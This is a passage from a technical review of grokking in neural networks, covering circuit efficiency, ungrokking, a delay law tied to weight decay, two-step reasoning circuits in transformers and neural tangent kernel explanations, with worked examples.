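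The two accounts also differ on the role of memorisation. A mask might help by removing the connections that a memorising subnetwork would use, so the grokked-ticket result fits the competition account as well as the feature account. Keeping an embedding in 16 dimensions might also make memorisation harder. But the networks that Jeong and colleagues moved into the subspace only once could use all 120 dimensions afterwards, and the rotated networks were never restricted. Both kinds could still have memorised, yet both generalised sooner, so good starting features are enough to shorten the delay without disabling memorisation. The median restricted network generalised by step 150, whereas some of the ordinary networks took until step 390 to memorise, so a network can learn the rule without a long memorising phase.

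Competition still appears in the ordinary runs. Jeong and colleagues separated the part of each network's scores that used the group's structure from the part that only reproduced memorised answers. The memorised part faded to zero only as test accuracy rose sharply. For most of the delay, however, the structured part couldn't solve the task either. At step 10,000, 96% of it used the +1 and −1 assignment, which can't identify the right answer among 60 candidates, so removing the memorised part then would not have revealed a working solution. The four-by-four matrices later became stronger than the +1 and −1 assignment, which stayed about as strong as before.

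The length of the delay also depends on how fast the network memorises. When Jeong and colleagues updated the weights after small batches of examples instead of after the whole training set, the network found the subspace in about a fortieth as many epochs but took about three times as many to memorise. It then memorised and generalised at almost the same time. Starting in the right subspace still made generalisation 74 times faster, so good features help even when there is no visible delay.

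These findings apply to tasks whose symmetries are known and visible in the inputs. When Jeong and colleagues put an ordinary encoder between the symbols and the network, the calculated subspace was no better than a random one, and the subspace is not defined for tasks without algebraic structure. A grokked mask can be found without knowing these symmetries, so Minegishi and colleagues could also use one on handwritten digits, but finding it requires first training a network through the whole delay.

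## Weight norm, data size and model size as causes of the delay

Howe's networks generalised fastest when they had both good features and a low weight norm, so it is unclear what the norm contributes. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the generalising circuit takes over from the memorising circuit because it produces the same output with smaller weights.

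### Circuit efficiency

A network that already gets every training example right can still lower its loss by enlarging its scores, because the usual classification loss keeps falling as the gap between the right answer's score and the others grows. Larger scores need larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it needs little weight norm for a given score.

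Suppose that a generalising circuit G needs a norm of 2 to produce an output of 1, and a memorising circuit M needs a norm of 3. In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, doubling every weight quadruples the output, so the norm grows as the square root of the output. An output of 4 then requires a norm of 4 from G or 6 from M. The decay penalty is half the squared norm, so it is 8 for G and 18 for M. Moving one unit of output from M to G lowers the penalty by 2.5 without changing the fit to the training examples, so the penalty is lowest when G produces all of the output.

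The result depends on how the norm grows with output. If the norm were proportional to the output, producing an output of 4 with G alone would give a weight penalty of 32, while taking 2.77 from G and 1.23 from M would give only 22.2. Varma and colleagues prove that the most efficient circuit produces all the output if output grows at least as fast as the square of the norm, and that every circuit contributes if output grows more slowly.

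For grokking, the theory needs three conditions:

- One circuit generalises, and another fits only the training data.
- The generalising circuit is more efficient.
- The network learns the generalising circuit more slowly.

To check that these three conditions are enough to produce the delay, they simulated two lookup tables whose strengths gradient descent could adjust. The usual delay appeared when all three held. When the generalising table was the less efficient one, the test loss stayed high, and when both tables strengthened at the same speed, there was no delay.

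Efficiency explains why the generalising circuit eventually replaces memorisation, but not why the network learns that circuit slowly. Varma and colleagues leave that question open. Slow feature learning is one possible answer, so the efficiency theory is compatible with both accounts of the delay.

### The critical dataset size

A circuit that computes the rule already handles any new training example, whereas a memorising circuit needs more norm to store it. Memorisation should therefore require less norm than computing the rule for very small datasets, and more for large ones. The critical dataset size is the size at which the two circuits require the same norm. It should not depend on the strength of weight decay, because stronger decay raises the penalty on both circuits together.

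Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113 with one-layer transformers. They trained networks on random labels to measure memorisation alone, and on large training sets to measure generalisation alone. For the generalising networks, they checked that over 95% of the output's norm came from the rotation method. For a fixed score, the memorising networks needed a larger weight norm as the dataset grew, while the generalising networks needed the same weight norm at every dataset size. Individual runs varied widely, and some memorising networks were more efficient than some generalising ones.

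The theory also predicts that grokking can reverse, an effect called ungrokking. In the experiments, networks trained on all 12,769 pairs until they answered every pair correctly, then continued training on a small subset. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy fell from near 100% to near zero, although training accuracy stayed perfect. The drop was sharp, and the subset size at which it occurred hardly changed with the strength of weight decay. Ungrokking also occurred on other modular operations and on permutations.

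Near the critical dataset size, both circuits might contribute to the output, so that test accuracy rises late and only partway. Varma and colleagues call this semi-grokking. They trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, and at least six ended in this state. Others were in it only temporarily. One network, trained on 1,532 pairs, reached about 55% test accuracy after 8 million epochs, stayed there for 10 million more, and then rose to 100%.

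Ungrokking is strong evidence for competition. The smaller dataset contained nothing that contradicted the rule, and the network already had the features to compute it, yet it went back to memorising. Good features are therefore not enough to keep a network generalising when memorisation requires a smaller weight norm. But the experiment shows only which solution training eventually settles on, and does not measure how much of the original delay came from competition.

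Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network learns. Networks that had already grokked fell to about 70% accuracy with 800 to 1,000 pairs, whereas a network trained from scratch reached a similar accuracy with about 2,000. They also acknowledge that the theory does not cover grokking without weight decay, but suggest that gradient descent may itself favour efficient circuits, which would have a similar but slower effect.

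### Why an efficient circuit need not be sparse

On parity, a sparse subnetwork may take over because it uses weight norm more efficiently. Its six neurons compute the rule, so they contribute to the right answer on all 1,000 training examples, whereas neurons that store particular examples help with only a few. The six may therefore need less total norm to fit the training set, in which case weight decay would shift the output to them.

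But weight decay need not favour fewer neurons, as the four- and eight-neuron parity solutions showed. For an input of 1, a ReLU neuron with one incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 2 contributes 4 to the score, and its squared weights add up to 8. Four neurons, each with incoming and outgoing weights of 1, together give the same two totals. The two circuits are therefore equally efficient, although one uses four times as many neurons.

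This helps explain why Sager and colleagues could spread the rotation method over almost a whole layer without destroying generalisation. Efficiency can explain why the memorising circuit is replaced, but it predicts that few neurons will survive only where using fewer neurons also lowers the weight norm.

### A law for the length of the delay

If the delay is the time weight decay needs to remove an expensive solution, it should be possible to calculate it. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, start from the squared weight norm V. Let V_mem be its value when the network has memorised the training data, and V_gen its value once the network generalises. At memorisation the gradient is close to zero, so they treat weight decay as the main influence. If each step multiplies V by (1 − ηλ), where η is the step size and λ the strength of the decay,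 then after t steps

V = V_mem × (1 − ηλ)ᵗ.

Setting V equal to V_gen and taking logarithms gives t = ln(V_mem/V_gen) / (−ln(1 − ηλ)). For small ηλ, −ln(1 − ηλ) is almost equal to ηλ, so

delay ≈ ln(V_mem/V_gen) / (ηλ).

With η = 0.001, λ = 1 and a norm ratio of 10, the delay is 2.303/0.001, or about 2,300 steps. Halving the weight decay doubles the delay, whereas the norm ratio has to rise tenfold, from 10 to 100, to have the same effect.

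The constant in this formula is uncertain. Weight decay multiplies each weight by (1 − ηλ), so on its own it multiplies the squared norm by (1 − ηλ)², or about 1 − 2ηλ. Shrinkage at that rate would halve the delay to 1,150 steps. The measured rate was 1.41ηλ, which gives about 1,630 steps. Truong and colleagues attribute the excess over ηλ to their optimiser, AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight. But the measured rate is below the 2ηλ expected from weight decay alone, probably because the gradient offsets some of the shrinkage.

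They tested the law in 293 runs, mostly with a one-layer transformer on modular addition. R² in the table is the share of the variation that a straight-line fit accounts for.

| What they varied or predicted | Reported fit | Where the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, 0.1 to 1 | R² = 0.97 | ten times the decay brought generalisation forward sixfold |
| Step size, 0.0001 to 0.002 | R² = 0.92 | a step size 20 times smaller took about 120 times as long |
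| Modulus, 53 to 127 | correlation of 0.91 with the predicted delay | at 127, the predicted delay was 1,004 steps and the measured delay 585 |
| Delay predicted just after memorisation, 60 runs | mean error of 34.6% | 57 of the 60 predictions were too long |

The law holds only for a middle range of weight decay. With λ at 0.01 or below, no network generalised within 15,000 steps. None did at λ = 5 either, because the decay prevented the networks from reaching a high-norm memorising solution.

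With a modulus of 97, the delay was about 3,320 steps for modular multiplication, compared with 950 for addition. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the higher norm of the memorising solution. But the norm ratio was 24 for multiplication and 14 for addition, so its logarithm was about 1.2 times as large, while the delay was 3.5 times as long. Something other than the fall in total norm must explain most of the difference, and an obvious candidate is the time the network needs to find the right features.

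### Can total norm be the cause?

Shrinking all weights by the same factor can't make a memorising network generalise. In a ReLU network without biases, it multiplies every score by the same positive number, so the highest-scoring answer stays the same. For the predictions to change, some weights have to change relative to others. On parity, this happens as a few neurons selectively grow.

Truong and colleagues' parity runs show that the total norm need not fall when a network learns the rule. In all 15 runs, the squared norm ended 1.64 to 1.97 times higher than at memorisation, and the network generalised no later than it memorised. They count this as a successful prediction, because under their theory a delay can occur only if the norm falls. But Merrill and colleagues found a delay on parity with a different optimiser and much weaker decay, so the delay depends on the training method as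 well as the task.

Interventions are clearer evidence here than correlations. Holding the total weight norm high delays generalisation, but the norm-matched controls showed that matching the norm of a successful network does not reproduce its success. The total norm seems to affect how fast a network can replace one solution with another, while the replacement itself depends on which weights grow and which shrink.

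### Model size and the race to memorise

The theories so far start from a network that has memorised its data. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, ask under what conditions a network memorises before it generalises. They trained two-layer transformers of many widths on half of the division table for various prime moduli, and measured a generalisation time and a memorisation time for each size. The generalisation time is the number of epochs a network needs to reach 99% accuracy on held-out pairs. The memorisation time is the number it needs to fit an equally large set of random labels, which follow no rule.

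They first estimated that a network can store about 0.785 bits per parameter. For division modulo 113, half the table has 6,328 pairs. A random label takes about 6.85 bits, so memorising all the labels takes about 43,000 bits, or 55,000 parameters. Grokking did not begin at this size, as networks with ample capacity to memorise the labels still generalised without a delay.

The delay appeared only in networks large enough to memorise faster than they generalised. Memorisation time depended mainly on f, the fraction of the network's capacity needed to store the labels. It was roughly 12 × e^(11.1f) epochs, or about 3,100 epochs when the labels need half the capacity and 37 when they need a tenth. Generalisation time also fell as networks grew, but more gradually at first.

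Grokking was consistent at a given network size if all ten runs had a delay. Across ten primes, the smallest size with consistent grokking had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the predicted size, at which the two times were equal, but was typically about 32% below it. Curves fitted to the two times also implied that consistent grokking would disappear for primes above about 168, with an uncertainty range of 149 to 193. Song and Ye still found it for primes above 168 at five combinations of prime and network size, but at none of the sizes they tried for 193, 197 or 199.

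A small network can skip memorisation because storing the examples takes longer than learning the rule, so not every network has to memorise first. This fits the idea that memorisation is a shortcut a network takes when it is quick. But memorisation and generalisation could proceed at different speeds without hindering each other, and the generalisation time already includes any interference from memorisation during the same run. So the results predict when a delay appears but do not show whether the memorising circuit causes it.

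### When more data slows learning

More data usually shortens the delay, but it does not always speed up learning. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026) reports an example in small transformers trained to fill in a score table for matching two strings of five DNA letters. An answer counted as correct only if all 36 entries in the table were right. The networks needed the fewest updates to reach high accuracy on new strings when they were trained on an intermediate number of examples. With larger datasets, they fitted the training data and generalised at almost the same time, but both took longer. Three-digit multiplication showed no comparable slowdown.

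To track memorisation, the researchers attached four random bits to each answer, which the network could only memorise. With few examples, the network learned the tables and the random bits at about the same speed, but with many it learned the tables first, even though they were much longer. With many examples, it was therefore fitting its training tables largely by using the rule, and adding examples could even make it fit the training set sooner. This is the reverse of grokking, where the network fits the training set before it learns the rule.

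To find the cause of the slowdown, So and colleagues studied cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1 and change according to their neighbours. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. When all starting rows are equally likely, neither neighbour alone gives any information about the result, just as two of the three relevant positions give none in sparse parity. In a small random sample, however, chance imbalances may let one neighbour predict the result slightly better than guessing, an advantage that shrinks as the sample grows.

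The researchers then supplied such clues deliberately by training networks on rows in which 13 to 15 of the 20 cells were 1. They tested these networks on ordinary rows. With larger datasets, the networks needed far fewer updates to generalise than networks trained on ordinary rows. In a separate comparison with 2,000 examples, removing the chance link between single neighbours and the first result made networks slower to fit the training data, but removing it also changed other statistics of the inputs.

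These clues resemble shortcuts because they help on the training rows and are useless on evenly distributed ones. But here they helped the network learn the rule, perhaps by giving gradient descent an initial direction towards the relevant inputs. Early reliance on a pattern that doesn't generalise therefore doesn't always hinder learning. The explanation for the slowdown in the DNA task remains tentative, because So and colleagues did not measure these clues there.

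### Delayed generalisation in linear models

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It has no hidden neurons, so it can't contain competing dense and sparse subnetworks, but it can still generalise late.

Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, trained one linear model to copy another from random examples. The training data vary a lot along some directions and little along others. Suppose the model's weights are equally wrong in two directions, and the data vary 100 times as much in the first as in the second. Training corrects the first error quickly. The second error contributes only a hundredth as much to the training loss as the first did, but both directions count equally on new data, so half the test loss remains. Training corrects the second error slowly because the gradient in that direction is small.

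Let r be the number of inputs divided by the number of training examples. For r below 1 and no weight decay, they derive a delay of about

ln(1/(1 − √r)) / (2η(1 − √r)²).

With 1,000 inputs, reducing the number of examples from 4,000 to 1,235 raises r from 0.25 to 0.81 and lengthens the delay roughly 80-fold, from about 1.4/η to about 115/η. The test loss falls smoothly, but test accuracy jumps because Levi and colleagues count a prediction as correct once its error falls below a fixed threshold. They therefore call the jump an artefact of the accuracy measure. That explanation does not directly apply to the 2022 division run, in which the held-out loss rose for most of the delay before it fell.

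When a model has more weights than training examples, the data leave some directions in weight space undetermined. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, prove that grokking can occur in this setting under weight decay, and that weakening the decay can make the delay arbitrarily long. A model with two weights shows the mechanism. The correct answer is always 0, both weights start at 1, and the only training example has the inputs (1, 0). With learning rate η = 0.1 and weight decay λ = 0.001, the data reduce the first weight to 1% of its starting value in about 44 steps. The second weight has no effect on the training example, so it shrinks only through weight decay and takes about 46,000 steps to fall as far. Until then, the model gives wrong answers for the input (0, 1).

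The delay here scales as 1/(ηλ), as in the delay law, but it depends on the part of the weights that the training data do not constrain rather than on the total norm. Xu and colleagues also found that training settings had qualitatively similar effects in small nonlinear networks. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) reports that adding irrelevant input dimensions can lengthen the delay, and that grokking also occurs in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting curves.

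Delayed generalisation doesn't require the weights to shrink. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) describes grokking without regularisation. In *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026) trained a linear classifier without weight decay, and its weight norm grew throughout. The two classes had unequal numbers of training points near the boundary between them, which pushed the classifier's boundary off centre. As the weights grew, this offset mattered less and the boundary slowly moved back. On test points close to the boundary, accuracy fell to 50% in some runs and recovered only after about a million epochs. On ordinary test points, accuracy was near 100% within about 100 epochs, and Vedantam and colleagues say they do not observe grokking in its usual form.

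These models can generalise late without competing subnetworks, so a delayed rise in test accuracy is not by itself evidence that such subnetworks exist. The same objection applies to the representation-learning account, because these linear models use fixed features.

The linear results limit the scope of both accounts but don't refute either on the tasks it was meant to explain. A network has to build new features to solve sparse parity, because no weighted sum of 40 inputs has the same sign as the product of three of them on every string. The evidence for subnetworks has to come from what researchers find inside particular networks.

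## Circuits in transformers that learn two-step reasoning

Researchers have also looked for circuits in transformers that learn to combine two stored facts. For example, a network that has learned that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in Chicago can work out where Barack's wife was born. Michelle, who links the two facts but is not named in the question, is called the bridge entity. The network memorises the answer if it stores "Barack, wife, birthplace → Chicago" as a separate fact. It composes the facts if it first retrieves Michelle and then uses her to retrieve Chicago. Both methods work on training questions, but only composition works reliably on new ones. In these experiments, the network has to answer without writing out the intermediate step.

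### A delay in learning to compose

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, generated 40,000 random facts by giving each of 2,000 invented entities 20 relations to other entities. The network trained on all of these facts, but 5% of them, called isolated facts below, never formed part of a two-step training question. The other 38,000 can be chained into roughly 720,000 two-step questions. The main run trained on about 274,000 of these, or 7.2 per fact.

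When an eight-layer transformer passed 99% training accuracy at about step 14,000, its accuracy on held-out questions built from ordinary facts had not exceeded 9.2%. That held-out accuracy approached 100% after about 50 times as many steps. On questions that combined two isolated facts, the network showed no sign of generalising after 2 million steps.

More two-step questions per fact shortened the delay. With 18 per fact, the network reached 96.7% on held-out questions before it had finished fitting its training data. Adding entities while keeping this ratio fixed did not change the relative speed of fitting and generalising. Wang and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the data matters, not its size, and present this as a correction to theories based on a critical dataset size. But every entity has 20 relations, so the ratio also fixes the share of all possible questions used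 in training (about 38% at 7.2 per fact and 95% at 18). The arithmetic experiments varied a similar quantity, the share of the table used for training, so the results may conflict with those theories less than they appear to.

### Tracing the circuit

At each layer, a transformer computes a vector, called a hidden state, for every word in its input. It reads from left to right, so the state at "wife" can depend on "Barack" but not on "birthplace". Wang and colleagues examined these states with two methods. The logit lens applies the network's output layer to an intermediate state, which shows the word that state most strongly favours. Causal tracing measures how much a state affects the answer:

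1. Run the network on "Barack, wife, birthplace", which gives Chicago, and record the hidden states.
2. Change the word at the position of interest so that the answer changes. For example, "Barack, mother, birthplace" gives Wichita. Record the states again.
3. Repeat the first run with one state replaced by its counterpart from the second, and check whether the answer changes.

The causal strength of that state is the share of examples in which the answer changes. Wang and colleagues measured it on 300 training questions at many points during training.

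In the grokked network, the lower layers retrieve the first fact and place the bridge entity in the layer-5 state at the first relation ("wife"). The layer-5 state at the second relation ("birthplace") carries that relation forward and does not change when the person or the first relation changes. The layers above combine the two states and retrieve the second fact.

The state holding the bridge entity had very little influence on the answer when the network had just fitted its training data, but its influence grew strongly during grokking. The second relation also became easier to read from its own layer-5 state, while the bridge entity was readable throughout. Wang and colleagues infer that the second step forms late and that the network had mostly linked whole questions directly to answers before then. They explain the change by circuit efficiency, Varma and colleagues' theory that weight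 decay favours the solution that needs less storage.

Training on single facts can explain why the bridge entity appears early. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* that the single-fact question "Barack, wife" produces the same state at "wife" as the two-step question does. Training on that fact therefore already makes the network represent Michelle there. In their own networks, the logit lens recovered the bridge entity for ordinary facts in 92.1% of cases during the memorising phase.

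Ye and colleagues then tested whether the network could use this information by moving the hidden state from one question to another. If the state for "Barack, wife" replaces the corresponding state in "Ada, boss, employer", a network that combines the two steps should name Michelle's employer. The network almost never did this during memorisation, but it did after it had generalised. Being able to read a bridge entity from a hidden state is therefore not evidence that the network reasons with it.

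In modular addition, a complete rotation circuit exists for some time before test accuracy rises. In two-step reasoning, there is good evidence for only the first half of the circuit during the delay. However, both tests measure the second half by the final answer, so they could miss a weak version that is outweighed by memorised answers. Neither study used a measure like Nanda and colleagues' restricted loss, which tests the circuit after removing the memorising components.

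### Why isolated facts fail in the second step

The circuit looks up the two facts in different layers, so any fact needed in the second step must also be stored in the upper layers. Training does not favor storing a fact there if the fact never occurs as a second step. Ye and colleagues tested this by training a network on questions that never used certain facts in the second step. The network consistently failed on new questions that used those facts in the second step, even though it could use them in the first.

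They also tested questions that mix an isolated fact with an ordinary one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such questions too, in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, and both studies found the same pattern.

| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | ordinary | rises after a delay |
| isolated | ordinary | rises later still |
| ordinary | isolated | does not rise |
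| isolated | isolated | does not rise |

Zhang and colleagues looked at what the upper layers do instead. On a single-fact question, the answer is already present by layer 5, and a simple linear map reproduces almost everything the upper layers do to it. The same kind of map worked much less well on two-step questions, where those layers have to bring in the bridge entity from another position. They then trained only the upper layers on isolated facts, presented as pairs of hidden states instead of words. Accuracy on the failing question types improved substantially, although the extra training included no two-step questions. This is good evidence that the upper layers had been the obstacle.

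Another remedy is to use the same weights in the lower and upper layers, so that both can use the same stored facts. Wang and colleagues found that this let the network combine isolated facts, though it took much longer to learn to do this than to combine ordinary facts.

Ordinary transformers trained to compare two entities, for example by age, also generalised late, but they succeeded even with isolated facts. A network can look up both ages in the same lower layers at the same time, so it needs no second copy of the facts. Grokking on two-step questions therefore produces a narrower ability than the word "rule" suggests, and how narrow it is depends on where the network stores its facts.

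### Whether the long training is worthwhile

In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a network that has grokked is better than one that reached the same accuracy sooner. They used transformers with shared weights, and their data had the same numbers of entities, relations and isolated facts as that of Wang and colleagues. Their test questions combined isolated facts.

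With ordinary training, the network fitted its data at about step 100,000. Over the next 200,000 steps, it began to produce the correct bridge entity in its middle layers for the test questions. It learned to turn this into correct answers only later, and its accuracy settled after about a million steps.

In a second version, they added training questions that paired each isolated fact needed for the test with an ordinary one, in both the first and the second position, but did not add the test questions themselves. Within 300,000 steps, every correct test answer came with a correctly recovered bridge entity. He and colleagues conclude that the network establishes the reasoning path early, using ordinary facts, and then gradually extends it to the isolated ones, so grokking does not create a new way of reasoning.

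This conclusion applies to a different delay from the one Wang et al. studied. He et al. used 18 two-step questions per fact, a ratio at which networks generalise to ordinary facts with almost no delay. Their "non-grokked" network could therefore already compose ordinary facts, but not isolated ones. The result does not show that a network that has only memorised its two-step questions uses the same path as one that has generalised, and the causal tracing suggests that the paths differ.

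In a third version, the researchers added isolated facts only in the second position. Test accuracy again rose late, but the logit lens did not reveal the bridge entity when the networks answered correctly. He and colleagues call this "fake grokking". The logit lens result alone is weak support for that label, since a network could represent Michelle in a form that the lens cannot decode. Their next experiment provides better support, because these networks also behaved differently in it.

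They fine-tuned the trained networks on 2,000 new facts about familiar entities. They also included 8,000 old facts to limit forgetting, and the two-step questions that could be answered from those facts. No training question combined a new fact with another fact.

When a new fact came first, networks with the circuit could often recover the bridge entity and complete the second step immediately. When it came second, they recovered the correct bridge entity but still failed, and needed either another long period of training or many more examples that used the new facts. The "fake grokked" networks learned the new facts but could not combine them with old ones at all.

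The network trained on the fuller data transferred as well as the one that had grokked, so the long delay brought no extra benefit. He et al. describe a trade-off between data and computation. Long training can make up for missing two-step examples, but it is unnecessary when the data includes enough of them.

Other comparisons favour grokked networks. Chou and colleagues froze networks trained on modular addition and fitted a linear readout for subtraction. The networks that had grokked consistently did better on new subtraction pairs than those that had not. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (Liang and Li, 2026) reports that it is easier to make a network forget selected data after grokking than before. But both studies compare networks that generalise with networks that do not. The comparison by He and colleagues, between two networks that both generalise, is a fairer test of whether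 the delay itself is useful.

### Circuit stability in a language model

The 2026 case study *Understanding Knowledge Acquisition and Release in Language Models via Circuits* extends the idea of a changing circuit to a pretrained language model, Llama-3.2-1B. It proposes that grokking occurs when a model's circuits become more stable across the subtasks of a task, and forgetting when they become less stable. It reports supporting evidence from factual retrieval, logical and commonsense reasoning, and tests of bias. It presents stability as a measure that researchers can calculate on the training set, without held-out examples.

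Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, gives a formal definition of circuit stability. The importance of a connection e in the model's computational graph, for a given subtask, is

c(e) = average of (loss without e − loss with e).

Each subtask gives a ranking of all connections by importance, and Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. For example, suppose four connections rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on one subtask and 1, 3, 2, 4 on another. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × 2/(4 × 15) = 0.8. Stability is the average correlation between subtasks, for the division of the task that makes this average lowest.

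Sun applied this to addition in Gemma-2-2b, a language model whose graph has more than 79,000 connections. The 64 subtasks covered every combination of lengths from one to eight digits for the two numbers. At a correlation threshold of 0.6, the subtasks fell into about five groups. The model apparently handles problems with the longer number first differently from those with the longer number second, since the two kinds fell into different groups and swapping the lengths sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

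Stability here measures how consistently connections are ranked across subtasks, not how many connections the circuit uses. Even a circuit that uses every connection is perfectly stable if the ranking is the same on every subtask. Rising stability would therefore be consistent with a change from many separate memories to one shared method, but it would not show that the shared method uses fewer components. The Llama study also describes grokking as an abrupt end to memorisation, which is broader than late generalisation on a task the network has already fitted.

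Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) provide separate evidence for the link with forgetting in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. They adapted Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to scientific questions using either supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, or reinforcement learning, which trains on rewards. Supervised fine-tuning disrupted existing circuits more and caused more forgetting. They did not test whether circuits stabilise during grokking.

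### Size and overlap of the circuits

Neither Wang and colleagues nor He and colleagues measured how many neurons or connections the memorising and generalising solutions use. Causal tracing showed that a particular pathway gained influence, and the logit lens showed what some hidden states contained. Wang and colleagues' simple circuit diagram is not evidence of sparsity, because each node is a whole hidden state of 768 numbers and the diagram omits weak connections.

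Their closest estimate of circuit size is the number of facts each circuit must store. In the main run, memorisation requires storing about 314,000 facts (40,000 single and 274,000 two-step). Composition, the general solution, requires at most 78,000, or about a quarter as many, because it stores all the single facts in the lower layers and a second copy of the ordinary ones in the upper layers. This supports the efficiency explanation, but an efficient circuit isn't necessarily sparse.

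Du and colleagues directly compared the circuit for memorised wrong answers with the circuit for correct answers to new questions, in a transformer that learned two-step questions with some wrong training answers. They estimated the importance of each connection and extracted the circuits needed to reproduce 90% to 99% of the network's preference for the answer. The circuits overlapped substantially, and the generalising circuit was often contained in the memorising one. Removing the bridge entity from the hidden states also weakened the memorised answers, although a network could in principle recall those without it.

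This partly supports the dense-to-sparse account, since the memorising circuit was the larger of the two, but it conflicts with the idea that the subnetworks are largely separate. However, as in Du and colleagues' addition experiment, the network generalised before it memorised, whereas in grokking memorisation comes first. Extracting both circuits from Wang and colleagues' network before and after the transition would be a more direct test.

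Whether circuits grow or shrink may also depend on the kind of learning. *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (2026) tracked circuit density (the share of possible connections present) in language models that were learning new concepts but not grokking. Density rose sharply during roughly the first 1.5 passes through the data and levelled off after about the fifth. During later forgetting, it rose briefly and then fell.

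## Measuring representations before and after the transition

Researchers can also follow a network through the delay by measuring the vectors it computes from its inputs, without first dividing it into circuits or subnetworks. Explanations based on representations start from these measurements.

### Waiting for structured embeddings

In the toy network of Liu and colleagues, which adds the vectors of two numbers and passes the sum to a decoder, the training pairs gradually force the vectors into a regular arrangement. Suppose the training set contains 0 + 4, 1 + 3, 1 + 5 and 2 + 4. If the decoder never gives the same answer to two different vector sums, the vectors for 0 and 4 must have the same sum as those for 1 and 3, and the vectors for 1 and 5 must have the same sum as those for 2 and 4. The steps from 0 to 3, from 1 to 4 and from 2 to 5 are therefore equal. This means that 0 + 5 and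 2 + 3 also have equal vector sums, although neither pair was in the training set. Once the network learns one of them, it can answer the other.

Liu and colleagues measure this order with a representation quality index, the share of all possible such equalities that hold. The index is 1 for vectors spaced equally along a line and almost always 0 for random ones. For the 55 different sums of the numbers 0 to 9, their theory predicts that the training data begin to determine the whole arrangement when they include about 40% of the sums, or 22. Trained networks showed a threshold at about the same point. Above it, the vectors became ordered faster with more data, consistent with the shorter delays that Power and colleagues had seen.

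A real decoder can also fit the training pairs when the embedding vectors are disordered, so Liu and colleagues describe training as a race between the decoder and the embeddings. The network memorises when the decoder learns quickly and the embeddings change slowly, and it generalises promptly when the embeddings learn somewhat faster than the decoder. Grokking occurs between these two cases.

They found a similar pattern in a transformer trained on addition modulo 53. Its embeddings formed a visible circle when it generalised perfectly. The effective number of dimensions rose until generalisation and fell sharply only afterwards. They describe this fall as the stage when the decoder "prunes" the rest of the embedding space. In this network, concentration in a few dimensions seems to have followed the good representation rather than produced it.

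### The neural tangent kernel

Kumar and colleagues compare the features a network has at the start with those it has later. Their tool is the neural tangent kernel, a number for every pair of inputs. It measures how much a small training step that raises the output for one input also raises the output for the other. Formally,

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

where ∇f(x) lists how strongly the output for x responds to each weight.

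If the kernel hardly changes during training, the network is in the lazy regime. It behaves like a linear model that combines fixed features, though those features may be complicated functions of the input. The kernel changes in the rich regime because the network is learning new features.

A toy network with four weights shows the difference:

f(x₁, x₂) = α[(u₁v₁ − 1)x₁ + (u₂v₂ − 1)x₂].

All four weights start at 1, so the output starts at zero, and the correct answer is 3x₁. Divided by α², the kernel is (u₁² + v₁²)x₁x₁′ + (u₂² + v₂²)x₂x₂′. For the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) it starts at 2 − 2 = 0, so a small training step on one input does not change the output for the other. With α = 1, training has to raise u₁ and v₁ to 2, and the kernel becomes 8 − 2 = 6. The two inputs now count as similar, which is right because only x₁ matters. With α = 100, the product u₁v₁ only has to reach 1.03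 and the kernel only rises to 0.06, so the network fits the same function with almost no change to its features.

Multiplying the output by a large α can make a network lazy. Large starting weights have a similar effect, and Kumar and colleagues use this to explain the link that earlier work found between weight norm and grokking.

### Fitting first with the wrong features

Kumar and colleagues demonstrate the transition on a task whose answer is half the square of a weighted sum of D inputs. A network with fixed features needs on the order of D² examples to learn the task, while one that learns features needs on the order of D. If the number of examples falls between these, the network can generalise only if its features change.

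The network's initial features also favour linear functions, although the correct answer has no linear part. The initial kernel gives linear functions a strength of 1/D and quadratic ones 2ε/D², where ε is a parameter of the activation function. With D = 100 and ε = 0.1, linear functions are 500 times as strong. The network first fits a linear function, and the test loss rises. Later its neurons turn towards the relevant direction, and the test loss falls. This happens without weight decay, while the weight norm increases.

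Two interventions support this explanation. Lowering α shortened the delay until it disappeared, including in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. Kumar and colleagues also varied how well the labels suited the initial kernel. With well-suited labels, training and test loss fell together. With moderately suited labels the network grokked, and with badly suited labels it never generalised. In *Asymptotic Dynamics for Delayed Feature Learning in a Toy Model*, Bordelon, Kumar and colleagues derived a formula for the gap between training and test loss and found that the gap arises only when the network trains repeatedly on the same examples.

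The same reasoning applies to sparse parity. The number of examples a fixed kernel needs to learn a product of k inputs grows as Dᵏ, which is 64,000 for the (40,3) task, ignoring constants. Merrill and colleagues used 1,000, so a lazy network would fail on new strings whether or not a better subnetwork was competing with it.

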